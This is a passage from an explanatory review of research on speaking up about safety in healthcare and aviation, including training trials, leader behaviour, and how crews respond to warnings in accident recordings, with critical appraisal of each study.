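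In *Training novice anaesthesiology trainees to speak up for patient safety* (2019), 22 beginners went through four simulated cases in a week-long boot camp, and half of them also had a lesson on speaking up. Everyone's scores rose over the week, with no significant difference between the groups. The lesson's effect appeared only in a follow-up questionnaire, where those who had attended it still reported a more assertive attitude and the others had returned almost to their starting level. Practice looks more useful than instruction here, but every trainee had the practice, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to simulated cases in which a senior makes a mistake.

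### The students who didn't see the error

*A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* (Violato, Stefura, Patey and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative of these trials. The participants were students of respiratory therapy (managing patients' breathing) at two colleges in Alberta. All of them learned CUS in class, and a randomly chosen half also played a computer simulation that they could finish only by using CUS to change a doctor's mind.

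Each student later joined an anaesthetist, played by an actor, who kept trying to push a breathing tube into a deteriorating patient. He ignored the first challenge and answered the second with "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here." Students passed only if they made three explicit challenges, so the exercise tested what a junior does when the senior has answered and is still wrong. Of the 50 students with usable data, 37 passed. The computer simulation made no significant difference. Of the 23 students who had played it, 18 passed, compared with 19 of the 27 who had not.

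The students took a second test some months later, after they had worked with real patients. A doctor inserting a line into an artery broke sterile procedure three times, each more obvious than the last. He wore unclean gloves, laid the line on a non-sterile pad, then dropped it in the bin, took it out and carried on. Of the 34 students who came back, 19 challenged him successfully, and the two groups did equally well. Only three used any part of CUS. The others may have forgotten it, or thought its wording too dramatic for a calm procedure.

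Many of those who said nothing had not noticed anything wrong. On the videos, students looked straight at the doctor, or moved the pad for him, but later could not remember the breach. When the instructor described it, almost all of them could explain why it was wrong. Violato and colleagues attribute this to inattentional blindness, the failure to see something in plain view while concentrating on something else, in this case the patient's ventilator. *The Behavioural Nature of Safety Voice* counts people as silent only if they were worried, so by its standard these students were not silent. If a trial had recorded only speech, researchers would have classed them as too timid to speak, and a training designer who believed that would have prescribed more assertiveness training.

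The largest difference in the trial was between the two colleges, which the researchers had not planned to compare. In the first test, 19 of 20 students at one college succeeded, against 18 of 30 at the other. When asked why, staff at the stronger college credited an instructor who ran many of its simulations and had pressed students to challenge authority from the start of the programme. The other college had no similar instructor. This explanation is a guess made afterwards from informal conversations, and the colleges may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap of 35 percentage points is far larger than any effect of the computer simulation, and years of attention from one teacher are a more plausible cause of a lasting habit than a single session on a screen.

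### What the reviews add

Reviews that pool many studies are more encouraging than these trials. *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up in cases of medical errors* (Chen, Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) combined eleven studies and found that training significantly improved nurses' speaking up. The programmes that worked had structured content, several teaching methods and enough time. The Boston workshop combined teaching with a script and role-play, but it lasted only fifty minutes.

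*Effectiveness of speak-up training programs for clinical nurses* (2022) covers 21 studies published between 1981 and 2020 and sorts their outcomes into the four levels that training researchers commonly use: whether people liked the course, learned from it, or behaved differently at work, and whether results improved. All 21 studies measured learning, but only two measured behaviour. One measured results for the nurses themselves, and none measured results for patients. So when a review in this field reports better speaking up, much of the evidence probably comes from questionnaires and classroom exercises, where a nurse who has just learned a script is likely to use it.

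AHRQ PSNet's *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces*, from the US government's patient safety library, summarises an analysis of 34 studies that attributed the success or failure of programmes to psychological safety and to the relationships between ranks, professions and cultures in a workplace. A course for juniors does not directly change either. *A Systematic Review on Conditions Before and After Training of Teamwork Competencies* (2025) examined what hospitals do before and after a course to help staff keep using its lessons on the ward, such as coaching, posters and support from leaders. It found that these measures could help, but the evidence was of very low certainty because every study was observational.

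### Confidence and behaviour

Workshops can improve behaviour, though sceptics often say they raise only confidence. Chen and colleagues found an improvement in behaviour but none in attitude or confidence, and in the 2019 boot camp the trainees' confidence and performance both rose.

A milder version of the complaint, that people's own accounts are a poor guide to what they will do, has better support. AHRQ PSNet also describes an interview study in which paramedics and respiratory therapists said that simulation training in speaking up had stayed with them as they moved into practice. But when Violato and colleagues observed students in one of these professions, they found that the students had almost stopped using CUS within months. Both findings could be true if people remain convinced that they should speak up but forget the wording.

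A trainee's answers to a questionnaire after a workshop could easily differ from what he does on the ward. When he fills it in, he imagines that he has noticed an error, that the senior is wrong, and that the script is fresh in his mind. On the ward he has to notice the error while doing something else, and he will be unsure about it, which was the first hurdle the Boston anaesthetists named. The senior has usually not taken the workshop, and the trainee has to work with him the next day. Practice in the room where the error happens, with the people who will be there, would address more of these problems than a lecture does. The boot camp and the Alberta instructor both offer some support for this, though neither is strong evidence.

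### Do staged errors measure the real thing?

All of these trials used actors or staged cases, and people probably speak up more readily in a simulator than at work because nobody's career is at risk. The Alberta students also knew that the study was meant to improve their speaking up, so they had reason to expect a senior who needed correcting. In their second test, the doctor gave way at the third challenge, which a real doctor might not do. If a quarter of students fail under those conditions, the share who would fail in a real operating theatre is probably higher.

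Hierarchy can feel real even in a simulation. In *Facing hierarchy*, trainee obstetricians worked with a supervising doctor who endorsed a wrong decision. A more senior trainee whom they knew played the supervisor, but they still described the hierarchy as palpable. One trainee did not challenge her, explaining that "she's a staff" while the trainee was "in a training program". A staged error may even make participants speak up less than they would in practice, if they attribute a senior's strange behaviour to the artificial setting.

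These distortions affect the absolute rates more than the comparisons, because trained and untrained staff face the same actor in the same artificial scene. Comparisons can still be biased if the workshop reveals what the simulation is testing. The Boston anaesthetists who had spent fifty minutes on speaking up earlier in the same course could have guessed this, which should have made the workshop look more effective than it was, but it showed no benefit. The nurses in Oner's trial did not know they were being tested, so their result is the closest to ordinary work. They improved on one ward but not on the other, and their average scores after training were about two out of five.

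Most of these trials did not test whether speaking up improves the work. ECRI's *Speak-Up Techniques Result in Improved Outcomes in Simulated Anesthesia Induction* (2012) reports on 31 pairs of nurses and trainee anaesthetists who faced eight unexpected events while anaesthetising a simulated patient. The pairs who questioned and corrected each other more also performed better technically. But nobody had assigned pairs to speak up, so the reason may be that abler pairs do both.

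## How does a leader make a challenge more likely?

A junior who has learned a script still has to guess how the senior will react. In the formula for speaking up, p × q × L > c, that guess covers q, the chance that the senior will heed the warning, and c, the harm to the junior from giving it. A leader can change both before anything goes wrong, and can also change p, the junior's estimated chance of being right about the error.

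### From the briefing to the controls

A leader can first make a challenge more likely in the opening briefing. A captain who says on the ground that he will go around unless the jet is stable at 1,000 feet gives his first officer a clear standard for judging the approach. If the jet passes 900 feet thirty knots too fast, the first officer needn't wonder whether the captain has some reason for it, so p is higher, and he can object by quoting the captain's own plan. A briefing also lets people speak once while nothing is at stake, and a nurse who has done so has some idea how the surgeon reacts. *Nurses' voice* (Krenz, Burtscher and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research that found benefits when several team members contributed to the briefing before an operation.

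In the briefing, the leader can ask for correction: "If I go below 135 knots, tell me and I'll add power." The request lowers c, because a first officer who then speaks is doing what the captain asked, and the promise to add power raises q. "Speak up if you see anything" does less, since the junior must still decide what is worth mentioning. *The Role of Psychological Safety* (2023), a text for leaders, describes a hospital where each member of a team received an invitation with a personal explanation of why their view was wanted. Morath, who led the effort, also introduced confidential "blameless reporting" and ran as many as 18 focus groups.

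Admitting fallibility mainly affects p, the junior's estimate of the chance of an error. Amy Edmondson, a Harvard professor who did much of the research on psychological safety, suggests the words "I may miss something. I need to hear from you", according to *Psychological Safety Vital to Patient Care* (2017). In the earlier example, reassurance from a captain who is right nine times in ten cut p from 0.3 to about 0.045, too low to justify a second warning. If the captain had mentioned beforehand that he was tired and new to the airport, the junior might expect him to be right only seven times in ten. After the same reassurance, p would be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 0.155, and a second warning would be worth nearly 8 instead of about 2. That is still less than the cost of 10, but if the captain has also asked for corrections and the cost has dropped to 5, the junior should speak again.

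The admission has to be true and fairly specific to help. A first officer who hears that the captain is new to the airport knows where to watch him more closely, but he learns nothing from hearing every morning that nobody is perfect.

Learning people's names also helps, though less. A nurse whom the surgeon has greeted by name has some reason to think he will see her as a colleague with a job to do when she speaks, and she knows what to call him when she needs his attention. Saying "we" should make a problem the whole team's, so "we need to watch his blood pressure" gives everyone in the room a reason to mention it. This can fail between professions, because a nurse may take a surgeon's "we" to mean the surgeons.

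A leader who asks for views before giving his own spares junior colleagues from having to contradict him. He also gets better information, because an opinion formed before he has spoken is a separate judgement, while agreement afterwards may only repeat his. At Portland, the flight engineer's "not enough" contradicted what the captain had just said. If the captain had asked "How many minutes of fuel do we have?", the engineer would have had to divide 5,000 pounds by 220 pounds a minute and say "about 22", which would not have required courage.

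The last of these measures is to let the first officer fly while the captain monitors. The captain, who finds it easier to object, is then the one watching for mistakes. The first officer should also come to see correction as an ordinary part of the job, since he may correct the captain on the next flight. In the NTSB's accident figures the captain was usually flying, which is consistent with this reasoning but doesn't prove it. The measure is limited because some decisions stay with the captain even when the first officer is flying. This was the case in both the Portland and Air Florida 90 accidents, where the fatal errors were the captains' decisions to go on holding at Portland and to continue the take-off on Air Florida 90.

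### Two surgeons, one wrong instruction

The best evidence that a leader's manner matters comes from a randomised trial reported in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues, 2014). The trial's 55 medical students learned on a keyhole surgery simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The surgeon encouraged 28 of them, chosen at random, with lines such as "Your opinion is important", and discouraged the other 27 with lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operation was otherwise identical, and in both groups the surgeon told the student to cut without burning.

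Students counted as speaking up if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 did so (82 per cent), compared with 8 of 27 in the discouraged group (30 per cent). Because the groups were small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 75 percentage points, but even 30 points is a large difference. The groups did not differ significantly in personality, sex or stage of training.

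The design isolates the leader's effect well. All the students had just learned the rule that the surgeon broke, so few can have doubted that something was wrong, and they were the ones holding the instrument. The groups differed in how they expected him to react. Even so, five of the encouraged students failed to question him and stop. A real surgical trainee usually has much more reason to be unsure whether the surgeon is wrong than a student told to skip one of two steps.

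The trial compared a script in which the surgeon encouraged students with one in which he discouraged them. It had no neutral script, so it cannot show how much encouragement helps. If 75 per cent of students would have spoken up to a neutral surgeon, encouragement added 7 points and discouragement took away 45. If 35 per cent would have done so, encouragement accounts for 47 of the 52 points between the two groups. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues word their main conclusion as a finding about discouragement, which is the more cautious reading. For the same reason, it would be unfair to conclude that leaders matter more than training because the Boston workshop had no detectable effect. The Boston study compared a course with no course, and none of its surgeons told people to hold back their questions.

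*We can do it!* (Weiss, Kolbe and colleagues, 2018) examines milder differences in leaders' language in teams of mixed professions. It separates implicit inclusion, meaning words such as "we" and "us", from explicit inclusion, in which a leader invites contributions or shows appreciation for them. It concludes that inclusive language promotes speaking up. The distinction matters in practice because a leader can say "we" without inviting anyone to contribute, and a nurse who is unsure whether "we" includes her may need a direct invitation.

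The size of such effects may also differ between simulated and real operations. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) point out in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* that effects found in controlled settings can be quite different in the field, sometimes even in direction, and that people who would keep quiet in a simulator may speak up in a real emergency out of fear. If so, a leader's opening words matter most for doubts that do not yet feel dangerous, such as the crew's remarks about fuel at Portland a quarter of an hour before the engines began to fail.

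### What staff say about their leaders

Surveys cover far more people, and in their real jobs. *Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) surveyed 1,440 staff of 23 intensive care units for newborns in the United States and Canada. It introduced the term *leader inclusiveness* for a leader's words and deeds that invite and appreciate others' contributions. Nurses and respiratory therapists rated the doctors in charge on three statements, including that physicians ask for the input of other professional groups. Staff also rated how safe they felt raising problems in the unit.

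Doctors felt safest, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists, but the gaps varied considerably between units. Units whose doctors scored high on inclusiveness had more psychological safety and a smaller gap between doctors and other staff. Inclusiveness accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in psychological safety between units. Staff in units with more psychological safety were also keener to join projects to improve care.

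These results could mean that inviting leaders make people feel safe, or that people in happy units think well of their doctors. Nurses and therapists supplied every rating of the leaders and, judging by the numbers in each profession, about nine in ten of the ratings of safety, so general contentment or grievance would move both scores in the same direction. The narrower gap doesn't show which explanation is right, since the people who felt safer in those units were the ones who had rated the doctors highly. Nembhard and Edmondson had good reason not to let doctors rate themselves, because a doctor may think he is inclusive when nobody else does, but that doesn't remove the bias from having largely the same people rate both leaders and safety.

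Fewer than half of the staff they contacted replied. The researchers acknowledge that those who felt unsafe or excluded may have been the least likely to answer, which would make some units look better than they were. Nobody observed whether anyone in these units spoke up. The survey measured a feeling that ought to precede speaking up, and, as with Fischer's European pilots, such answers may be a poor guide to what people say.

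A later survey has a more serious form of the same weakness. Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Affirms the Value of Psychological Safety in ICU teams* reports that staff who rated their leaders as more inclusive felt safer, and that those under more job strain felt less safe. Both ratings came from the same person, and strain could well lower both. The researchers suggest that leaders ask for input, explain the reasons for key decisions and admit uncertainty. Explaining reasons is useful because a junior who knows why a surgeon chose a plan can tell when the reason no longer holds.

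The 18 surgical residents interviewed for *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016) named a supervisor's approachability as one influence on whether they voiced a concern about a clinical decision. The others were the department's culture, their own knowledge, the strength of the evidence and the risk to the patient. They also felt torn between their duty to the patient and the supervisor's right to decide. An approachable supervisor can ease that conflict by making it clear that residents can raise concerns without taking over the decision.

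### When a consultant walks in

Krenz and colleagues filmed 78 nurses, residents (doctors in specialist training) and consultants (senior doctors) in 39 simulated emergencies at a Swiss university hospital, rather than relying on self-report. Scenarios lasted about twelve minutes and usually began with two nurses, or a nurse and a resident. More senior doctors joined as the patient got worse. The researchers divided the films into 81 phases, starting a new one when someone of equal or higher rank came in. They scored hierarchy by adding 0 for each nurse, 1 for each resident and 2 for each consultant in the room, and timed how long it took a nurse to raise a suggestion, problem, opinion or doubt.

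Each extra point of hierarchy was associated with a delay of about 30, apparently in seconds, in nurses' contributions, so a consultant's arrival would add about a minute. The delay was also longer when one person did most of the directing and questioning. The researchers had expected nurses to speak less often overall, but they did not, and the researchers concluded that hierarchy delays nurses' contributions without preventing them. A delay matters most when time is as short as it was on the Air Florida take-off run.

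There are other explanations for the pause. The clock restarted whenever a doctor arrived, and by then a nurse might already have said what she had noticed. The newcomer may also spend the first minute hearing the history of the case. In 28 of the 81 phases no nurse spoke up, and the researchers recorded the length of the whole phase as the delay. The score also rises with every doctor who joins, so it reflects the number of doctors as well as the authority gradient. The study did not assign consultants to rooms at random. It is good evidence that nurses take longer to speak when more doctors are present, but weaker evidence that awe is the reason.

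When he arrives, a consultant can easily ask the nurse what she has seen so far instead of waiting for her to find a gap in the conversation. She has usually been with the patient longest.

### Does the invitation mean anything?

If a surgeon reads "please speak up if you have any concerns" from a card every morning while looking at the scans, his staff will soon learn that the sentence doesn't predict how he behaves, and q and c will return to what they were before. The trial with the medical students could not test for this, because each student met the surgeon only once and had no past behaviour to compare with his words.

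Nembhard and Edmondson's definition of leader inclusiveness includes both inviting staff to speak and appreciating it when they do. Without an invitation, they argue, staff will be guided by a long history of not being asked. Without appreciation, the invitation's first effect will not last. On this reasoning, how a leader responds to the first interruption determines whether staff believe the next invitation. This was an argument for their definition, and their survey did not test the two parts separately.

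Inviting staff to raise concerns has some use even when it is only a ritual. Staff can't judge a surgeon's temper from a routine invitation, but it makes the invitation a hospital rule, which a nurse can cite if the surgeon snaps at her. The surgeon can also use a question that is harder to ask absent-mindedly, such as "Which step worries you most today?" Unlike "Any concerns?", which is easy to meet with silence, this question needs an answer, and the surgeon has to listen at least long enough to know that the nurse has finished.

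Leaders can also learn to do this better. Nembhard and Edmondson describe a programme in which intensive care leaders spent 23.5 hours learning skills such as opening a conversation and seeking ideas from everyone involved. Their staff thought better of the unit's leadership and communication afterwards, but this is a change in opinion, not in observed behaviour.

### Time and command

Consultation takes time, and a crew that discusses everything may be slow or unsure who is in charge. The time needed is more of a problem in the middle of an emergency than for the measures described here, most of which take a sentence or two on the ground or before the first incision. Nobody proposes a vote on each decision either. According to Edmondson's slides for Boston University (2023), psychological safety does not mean being part of every decision or having a guarantee that one's ideas will prevail.

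A leader who takes charge need not discourage team members from speaking up, and being kind may not be enough to encourage them. Farh and Chen (2018), in *Leadership and member voice in action teams*, observed and surveyed surgical teams through 105 episodes. Team members spoke up more when the leader gave clear direction, both while preparing and while operating, and when the leader coached them. They did not speak up more when the leader was supportive, and during preparation, teams whose members knew one another well spoke up less.

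This finding may be compatible with that of Krenz and colleagues, who found that nurses spoke later when one person did most of the leading. Farh and Chen measured how much the leader directed, while Krenz and colleagues measured how unevenly the directing was spread, and a surgeon can give clear orders while others also give orders and ask questions. Clear direction may even help a junior, who can more easily notice a departure from the plan when somebody has stated it. However, both studies are observational, and a surgeon may give more directions because his team is telling him more.

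A captain can protect his authority and still invite challenge by saying in the briefing which calls he will act on without discussion. If he says he will go around whenever either pilot calls an unstable approach, he has made that decision himself, on the ground, with time to think. The first officer then only has to report at 1,000 feet that the approach is unstable.

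## What happens after someone speaks up?

When a first officer calls an unstable approach, whether the call helps depends on what the captain does next. In research on this question, *listening* means that response: acting on the concern, asking about it, dismissing it or ignoring it. It doesn't include the captain's attitude or whether the first officer felt heard, so researchers can identify it from a cockpit recording.

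### 172 accidents

Noort and colleagues collected 372 transcripts of accident recordings from three public websites. They kept 172 after removing duplicates, files they could not retrieve and transcripts not in English. The accidents happened between 1962 and 2018 and killed 11,001 people, by a rough estimate 15 per cent of all deaths in commercial and corporate aviation over that period.

The researchers divided the conversations into turns, a turn being everything one person says before somebody else speaks, and analysed 14,128 turns by captains, first officers and flight engineers. Research assistants marked every turn in which somebody raised a possible danger or sounded concerned. Reading out a checklist counted only if a concern came with it. They scored the response over the next three turns as 2 for immediate action, 1 for verbal agreement, 0 if the others ignored the concern, and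 −1 for disagreement or another negative response.

Somebody spoke up in all but two of the accidents. A bomb destroyed one of the two, Air India 182, so the crew probably had no hazard to mention. On average, crews raised a hazard in 14 per cent of their speaking turns.

Responses were mostly favourable, averaging 0.89, which is close to verbal agreement. The recordings contained only good listening in 82 accidents, a single poor response in three, and repeated poor listening in 33, with as many as 33 instances on one flight. The other 40 of the 158 transcripts with a listening score are unaccounted for. Noort and colleagues conclude that crews "often" ignored or rejected juniors' concerns, which describes the 33 accidents with repeated poor listening better than the whole sample.

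An exchange on Kalitta 808, which stalled and crashed while approaching the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay in 1993, is an example of poor listening. The flight engineer said, "You know, we're not gettin' our airspeed back there." The captain, who was searching for a light that marked the runway, replied, "Where's the strobe?"

Good listening did not always help. On SAS 751 the first officer raised the engine trouble several times and the crew understood it, but the engines had already sucked in ice from the wings. Before a US Air Force crash that killed 24 people, the co-pilot remarked, "lot of birds here", and the captain agreed, but the crew had no time to act.

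Transcripts with poorer listening also contained less speaking up, both overall and by juniors, and the aircraft suffered more damage. These links are weak, since listening accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in speaking up. Noort and colleagues infer that a bad response discourages the next warning, which is plausible and fits the trial in which a surgeon discouraged students. But they compared whole transcripts, not what juniors said before and after each rebuff, so another explanation is that crews too busy to answer one another may also be too busy to say much.

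### Why did speaking up fall after CRM began?

Noort and colleagues expected both speaking up and listening to improve after about 1981, when airlines began to introduce CRM. Listening did improve. But the share of turns that raised a hazard fell, by about 0.7 of a percentage point a year over the whole period. (Their conclusion says that speaking up "improved" after CRM, but their results show the opposite.)

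They offer two explanations. When captains listen the first time, crew members don't have to repeat themselves, so the number of warnings should fall. CRM may also have prevented the accidents in which crew members would have spoken up most. If a first officer gave a clear warning and the captain went around, the flight landed safely and never entered the data.

Longer recordings may be a third explanation. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, note that older recorders typically kept the last 30 minutes of sound, while those from the early 2000s onwards keep 120. Much of the extra hour and a half is routine flight. If a crew raises hazards in 20 of 100 turns, its share is 20 per cent. If the transcript also includes 100 turns of ordinary talk from earlier in the flight, the share falls to 10 per cent, although the crew said the same things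 about the danger. Asiana 214 had a 125-minute recording and the lowest share of any flight on which somebody spoke up, about 1 per cent. Longer recordings can't be the whole explanation, because some published transcripts include only a few lines from a long recording. Still, the share of talk is a poor measure of how ready a crew was to give a warning.

The evidence that listening improved also has a problem. Noort and colleagues report F(1, 133) = 1.685, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2, but they give p as below 0.001. The effect size they report would require an F of about 31. The F value may be a misprint, but a reader can't tell. Their finding that crews listened to juniors less than to captains has the same kind of mismatch.

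### Rank and power distance

Noort and colleagues also gave each flight the Hofstede power distance score of the country where the airline was registered. Neither this score nor a crew member's rank predicted speaking up by itself, but the combination did. Juniors spoke up more where power distance was low, and captains where it was high. The odds that a junior's speaking turn raised a hazard fell by a third with a 50-point rise in the score, about half the scale.

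In the recordings, juniors in high power distance countries kept quieter, but captains there responded to them no worse, as far as the study could detect. This only partly supports the usual account, in which juniors learn to keep quiet because captains brush them off. Noort and colleagues suggest that a junior's warning is a more extreme act in such a country and therefore harder to ignore. If juniors there wait until the danger is plain, captains will listen to the warnings they do give, and the recordings will not include their earlier doubts. In the formula for speaking up, the q a junior expects holds him back, and the captain might have listened if he had spoken up.

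Both historical trends, the fall in speaking up and the rise in listening, were stronger in countries with low power distance. Noort and colleagues conclude that CRM needs tailoring to countries with high power distance. That may be right, and it agrees with the poor reception of American courses abroad. But the weaker trends in those countries could also reflect a late start, which these data can't distinguish from a course that didn't suit the culture. Noort and colleagues used 1981 as the starting date for every airline, although CRM reached smaller operators and other countries later than the large American carriers. An airline that introduced its first course in 1995 would be counted as trained for the previous fourteen years.

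The score is also a crude measure of the people in the cockpit, because the researchers did not know the pilots' nationalities and many airlines employ foreign crews.

### What accident recordings cannot show

The sample contains only flights that ended in accidents, so we can't conclude from "all but two" that silence does not cause accidents or that speaking up does not prevent them.

Noort and colleagues found speaking up in 170 of their 172 accident transcripts, but they acknowledge that they cannot say how often it averts harm. Suppose crews met a serious hazard on 10,002 flights. Somebody spoke up on 10,000 of them, and the crew dealt with the hazard on all but 170. Nobody spoke up on the other two, and both aircraft crashed. An accident researcher would then also have 172 transcripts, with speaking up in 170, even though speaking up had worked more than 98 per cent of the time and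 silence had been fatal both times. The researcher could have the same transcripts if speaking up had never saved anybody. *Cockpit voice recorder transcript data* (2021), a companion paper by Noort and colleagues, points out that adding recordings of routine flights would help to settle the question, but airlines guard these closely.

The finding also doesn't contradict the survey in which airline crews reported staying silent on half the occasions when they could have spoken. The survey measured how often people stayed silent, whereas the accident study measured whether anybody spoke up at all. If seven concerns arise on a flight and crew members keep half of their concerns to themselves, the chance that they voice at least one is 1 − 0.5⁷, or about 99 per cent (assuming that each decision is independent), so almost every transcript would show somebody speaking up.

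A hazard can count as voiced even if it wasn't the one that mattered. A remark about the weather counts even if nobody mentions the altitude, and a hint counts as much as a command. Noort and colleagues illustrate "immediate action", the best response on their scale, with an exchange from the Portland flight. The first officer says, "We can't make anything," and the captain replies, "Okay, declare a mayday." The captain responded well, but the engines were already failing. The flight engineer's "not enough", more than twenty minutes earlier, was the remark that could have saved the flight.

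The coding adds some uncertainty. The researchers compared coders' judgements on two of the 172 transcripts, which contained 291 turns. Agreement on what counted as speaking up was moderate, at 0.62 (plausible range 0.53 to 0.71), where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers report no such check for the listening scores. Those scores also rank disagreement as the worst response, below ignoring the speaker, so a captain who correctly explains that a first officer has misread a gauge scores lower than one who doesn't reply.

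### Adding near misses

Pandolfo and colleagues tried to fix two of these weaknesses. They randomly selected 15 incidents with deaths, 15 with aircraft damage but no deaths, and 15 with neither. They also counted a refusal as good listening if the listener had engaged with the concern. They identified six kinds of response, of which the first four in the table count as engagement.

| Response | What the listener does | Example |
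|---|---|---|
| Implementing | Agrees and acts | Virgin Australia 669 begins its take-off on the wrong runway, the controller tells it to stop, and the crew stops |
| Declining | Refuses because the request is mistaken or impossible | After birds disable its engines, US Airways 1549 is offered a runway; the captain answers, "We're unable. We may end up in the Hudson" |
| Questioning | Checks what the speaker said or meant | At Tenerife, the KLM captain first answers the flight engineer's question with "What do you say?" |
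| Elaborating | Adds information and works on the problem | On UPS 1307 the first officer smells burning wood, and the crew discuss where it comes from until they identify a cargo fire |
| Dismissing | Brushes the concern aside or ignores it | "Where's the strobe?" on Kalitta 808 |
| Token listening | Agrees in words only | A Cessna pilot told to climb says that he is "climbing immediately" while the aircraft descends |

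The Tenerife example shows that one good response is not enough. The captain asked the engineer to repeat himself, which counts as engagement, but then ended the conversation with an emphatic yes.

Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in organizations*, reviewed earlier research on listening and found that it usually explained listeners' responses by their motives. The flight transcripts give a different impression. Open hostility was rare, and listeners who dismissed a concern mostly did so by carrying on with something else, as the Kalitta captain did. A captain absorbed in finding the runway may not be defending his authority, so a habit of stopping when a colleague mentions speed would help him more than a lesson in humility.

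Speakers who got no answer could try again more urgently, and sometimes someone else repeated the concern for them. In 1999 a United crew landed at night in thick fog, took a wrong turn and ended up at the edge of an active runway. They told the controller, who had no ground radar, several times. She told them to stand by, and a FedEx aircraft took off close above them. When they tried again, she said "Please don't talk" and cleared a US Airways flight to take off. Its crew, who had been listening on the same frequency, refused to go near any runway until someone had located the United aircraft. The controller asked United the questions that established its position only after this refusal. The two-challenge rule relies entirely on the first speaker to persist, but a bystander who has heard the concern can also repeat it, with the advantage that the leader hasn't yet dismissed him.

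The near misses add evidence, but all the incidents without deaths or damage came from air traffic control radio, which doesn't carry what pilots say to one another. They show how controllers and crews listen to each other, and provide almost no evidence on whether captains listen to first officers. The incidents with deaths came mostly from cockpit recordings, so any difference between crashes and near misses could be a difference between cockpit and radio communication. The sample also can't show how often good listening prevents accidents, because the researchers chose 15 incidents of each kind.

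The same three researchers then turned the six responses into a coding manual, described in *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025). They revised it over 40 transcripts, then had three people code 110 more. Agreement was 0.77 on one standard measure and 0.87 on the one Noort and colleagues used. A fourth coder, who had not helped develop the manual, did about as well on 50 of those transcripts. This is much stronger evidence of reliability than the check on two transcripts. However, declining, dismissing and token listening were rare, and coders differed noticeably in how often they used these codes, so the tool is least dependable at distinguishing a justified refusal from a brush-off.

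Pandolfo (2025), in the thesis *Safety listening*, applied the tool to 412 incidents. Listening helped crews recover an accurate picture of their situation, which was associated with less severe outcomes. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but crews are also more likely to survive emergencies that leave them time to discuss the problem.

### Elaine Bromiley

The standard medical case is the death of Elaine Bromiley in 2005, which Noort and colleagues cite as a fatal failure of listening. Staff struggled to get air into her lungs, and concerns about her airway were raised and dismissed.

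Hospitals may respond to concerns less well than cockpit crews do. In the cockpit and radio recordings, the most common responses were to act, add information and ask questions. The coding-tool paper contrasts these with an analysis of the scandal at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust where some 1,200 people died through poor care. The most common response there was to acknowledge a concern and then do nothing. Unlike pilots, doctors don't share the danger faced by the people in their care, and they have more time in which to let a complaint drop.

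### When the leader disagrees

A leader who invites concerns will get some that are wrong, and acting on all of them would be dangerous, so leaders need a good way to say no. In 2001 a controller who meant to instruct another aircraft told Japan Air Lines 907 to descend. The crew obeyed despite their own collision alarm's instruction to climb, and they narrowly missed the other aircraft.

The recordings suggest that a good refusal acknowledges the concern, gives a reason, and states what would change the decision. None of these studies tested the three parts together, so this is an inference from individual cases.

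A leader acknowledges a concern by repeating it, because "OK" doesn't show that he has understood. In 2017 the crew of Air Canada 759, who had mistakenly lined up with a taxiway where four aircraft were waiting, told the controller that they could see lights on the runway. He replied that there was no one on the runway but them. This was true, but it didn't address the lights. If he had said "You see lights on the runway?", he might have wondered what they were. A pilot on the taxiway then called out that the aircraft was heading for the taxiway, and the controller told the crew to abort the landing. People also tend to judge how well somebody has listened by whether he agreed, so acknowledging a concern stops a refusal from feeling like a brush-off.

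When a senior person rejects a suggestion, they should give a reason that the junior can check. On Trans-Air Service 671, a cargo flight that had lost engines, the first officer proposed landing at a military airfield. "Too short, too short!" said the captain. Because the captain had given a reason instead of only saying no, the first officer could check it by asking the controller how long the runway was. The controller said it was 4,000 metres, the captain changed his mind, and they landed there safely.

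A reason also helps the junior judge how much weight to give the refusal. "It's fine, I've compared it with the other engine" is more useful than "It's fine" because it lets the junior know that the captain has looked.

The condition is what would change the leader's mind, preferably a number or a time. At Portland, when the flight engineer objected that fifteen more minutes would run them low on fuel, the captain could have answered, "You think we don't have the fuel for fifteen minutes. I want the cabin ready first. At four thousand pounds we turn in, ready or not." The gauges reached 4,000 pounds at 17:57, when the aircraft still had about eighteen minutes of fuel. The engineer would then only have needed to read out the number. Without that condition, he would have had to reopen an argument with his captain, and the captain sent him to check on the cabin.

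Setting a condition also helps when the senior answers a challenge but is wrong, a case the two-challenge rule handles badly. If the senior has said what would prove him wrong, the junior knows when to challenge again and needn't decide whether the earlier challenge was answered. The senior can still cheat by choosing a condition that will never be met, or by changing it when the time comes, but he would have to do so in front of the junior who heard him set it.

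A refusal of this kind takes perhaps ten seconds, which is fine while holding at 5,000 feet but too long during a take-off run. In an emergency a single word has to do, and "unable" worked for US Airways 1549 because controllers and pilots both know what it means. When stopping carries little risk and there is no time to check, as on the Air Florida runway while the aircraft was still slow, the captain does better to stop first and hear the reasons afterwards.

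## Has crew resource management made flying safer?

Crew resource management (CRM) has probably made flying safer, but nobody has managed to measure by how much. Flying has become much safer since airlines began training crews in CRM in 1981, but over the same years they also bought better aircraft and simulators, and the accident record doesn't separate these effects. Most of the evidence for the training concerns what pilots think, know and do after a course.

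Researchers sort this evidence into the same four levels as the studies of speaking-up courses. The American training specialist Donald Kirkpatrick named them reactions, learning (which includes attitudes), behaviour and results, which for an airline means fewer accidents. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, a first officer may enjoy the seminar and remember the two-challenge rule but still say nothing during a bad approach.

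### What pilots think, know and do

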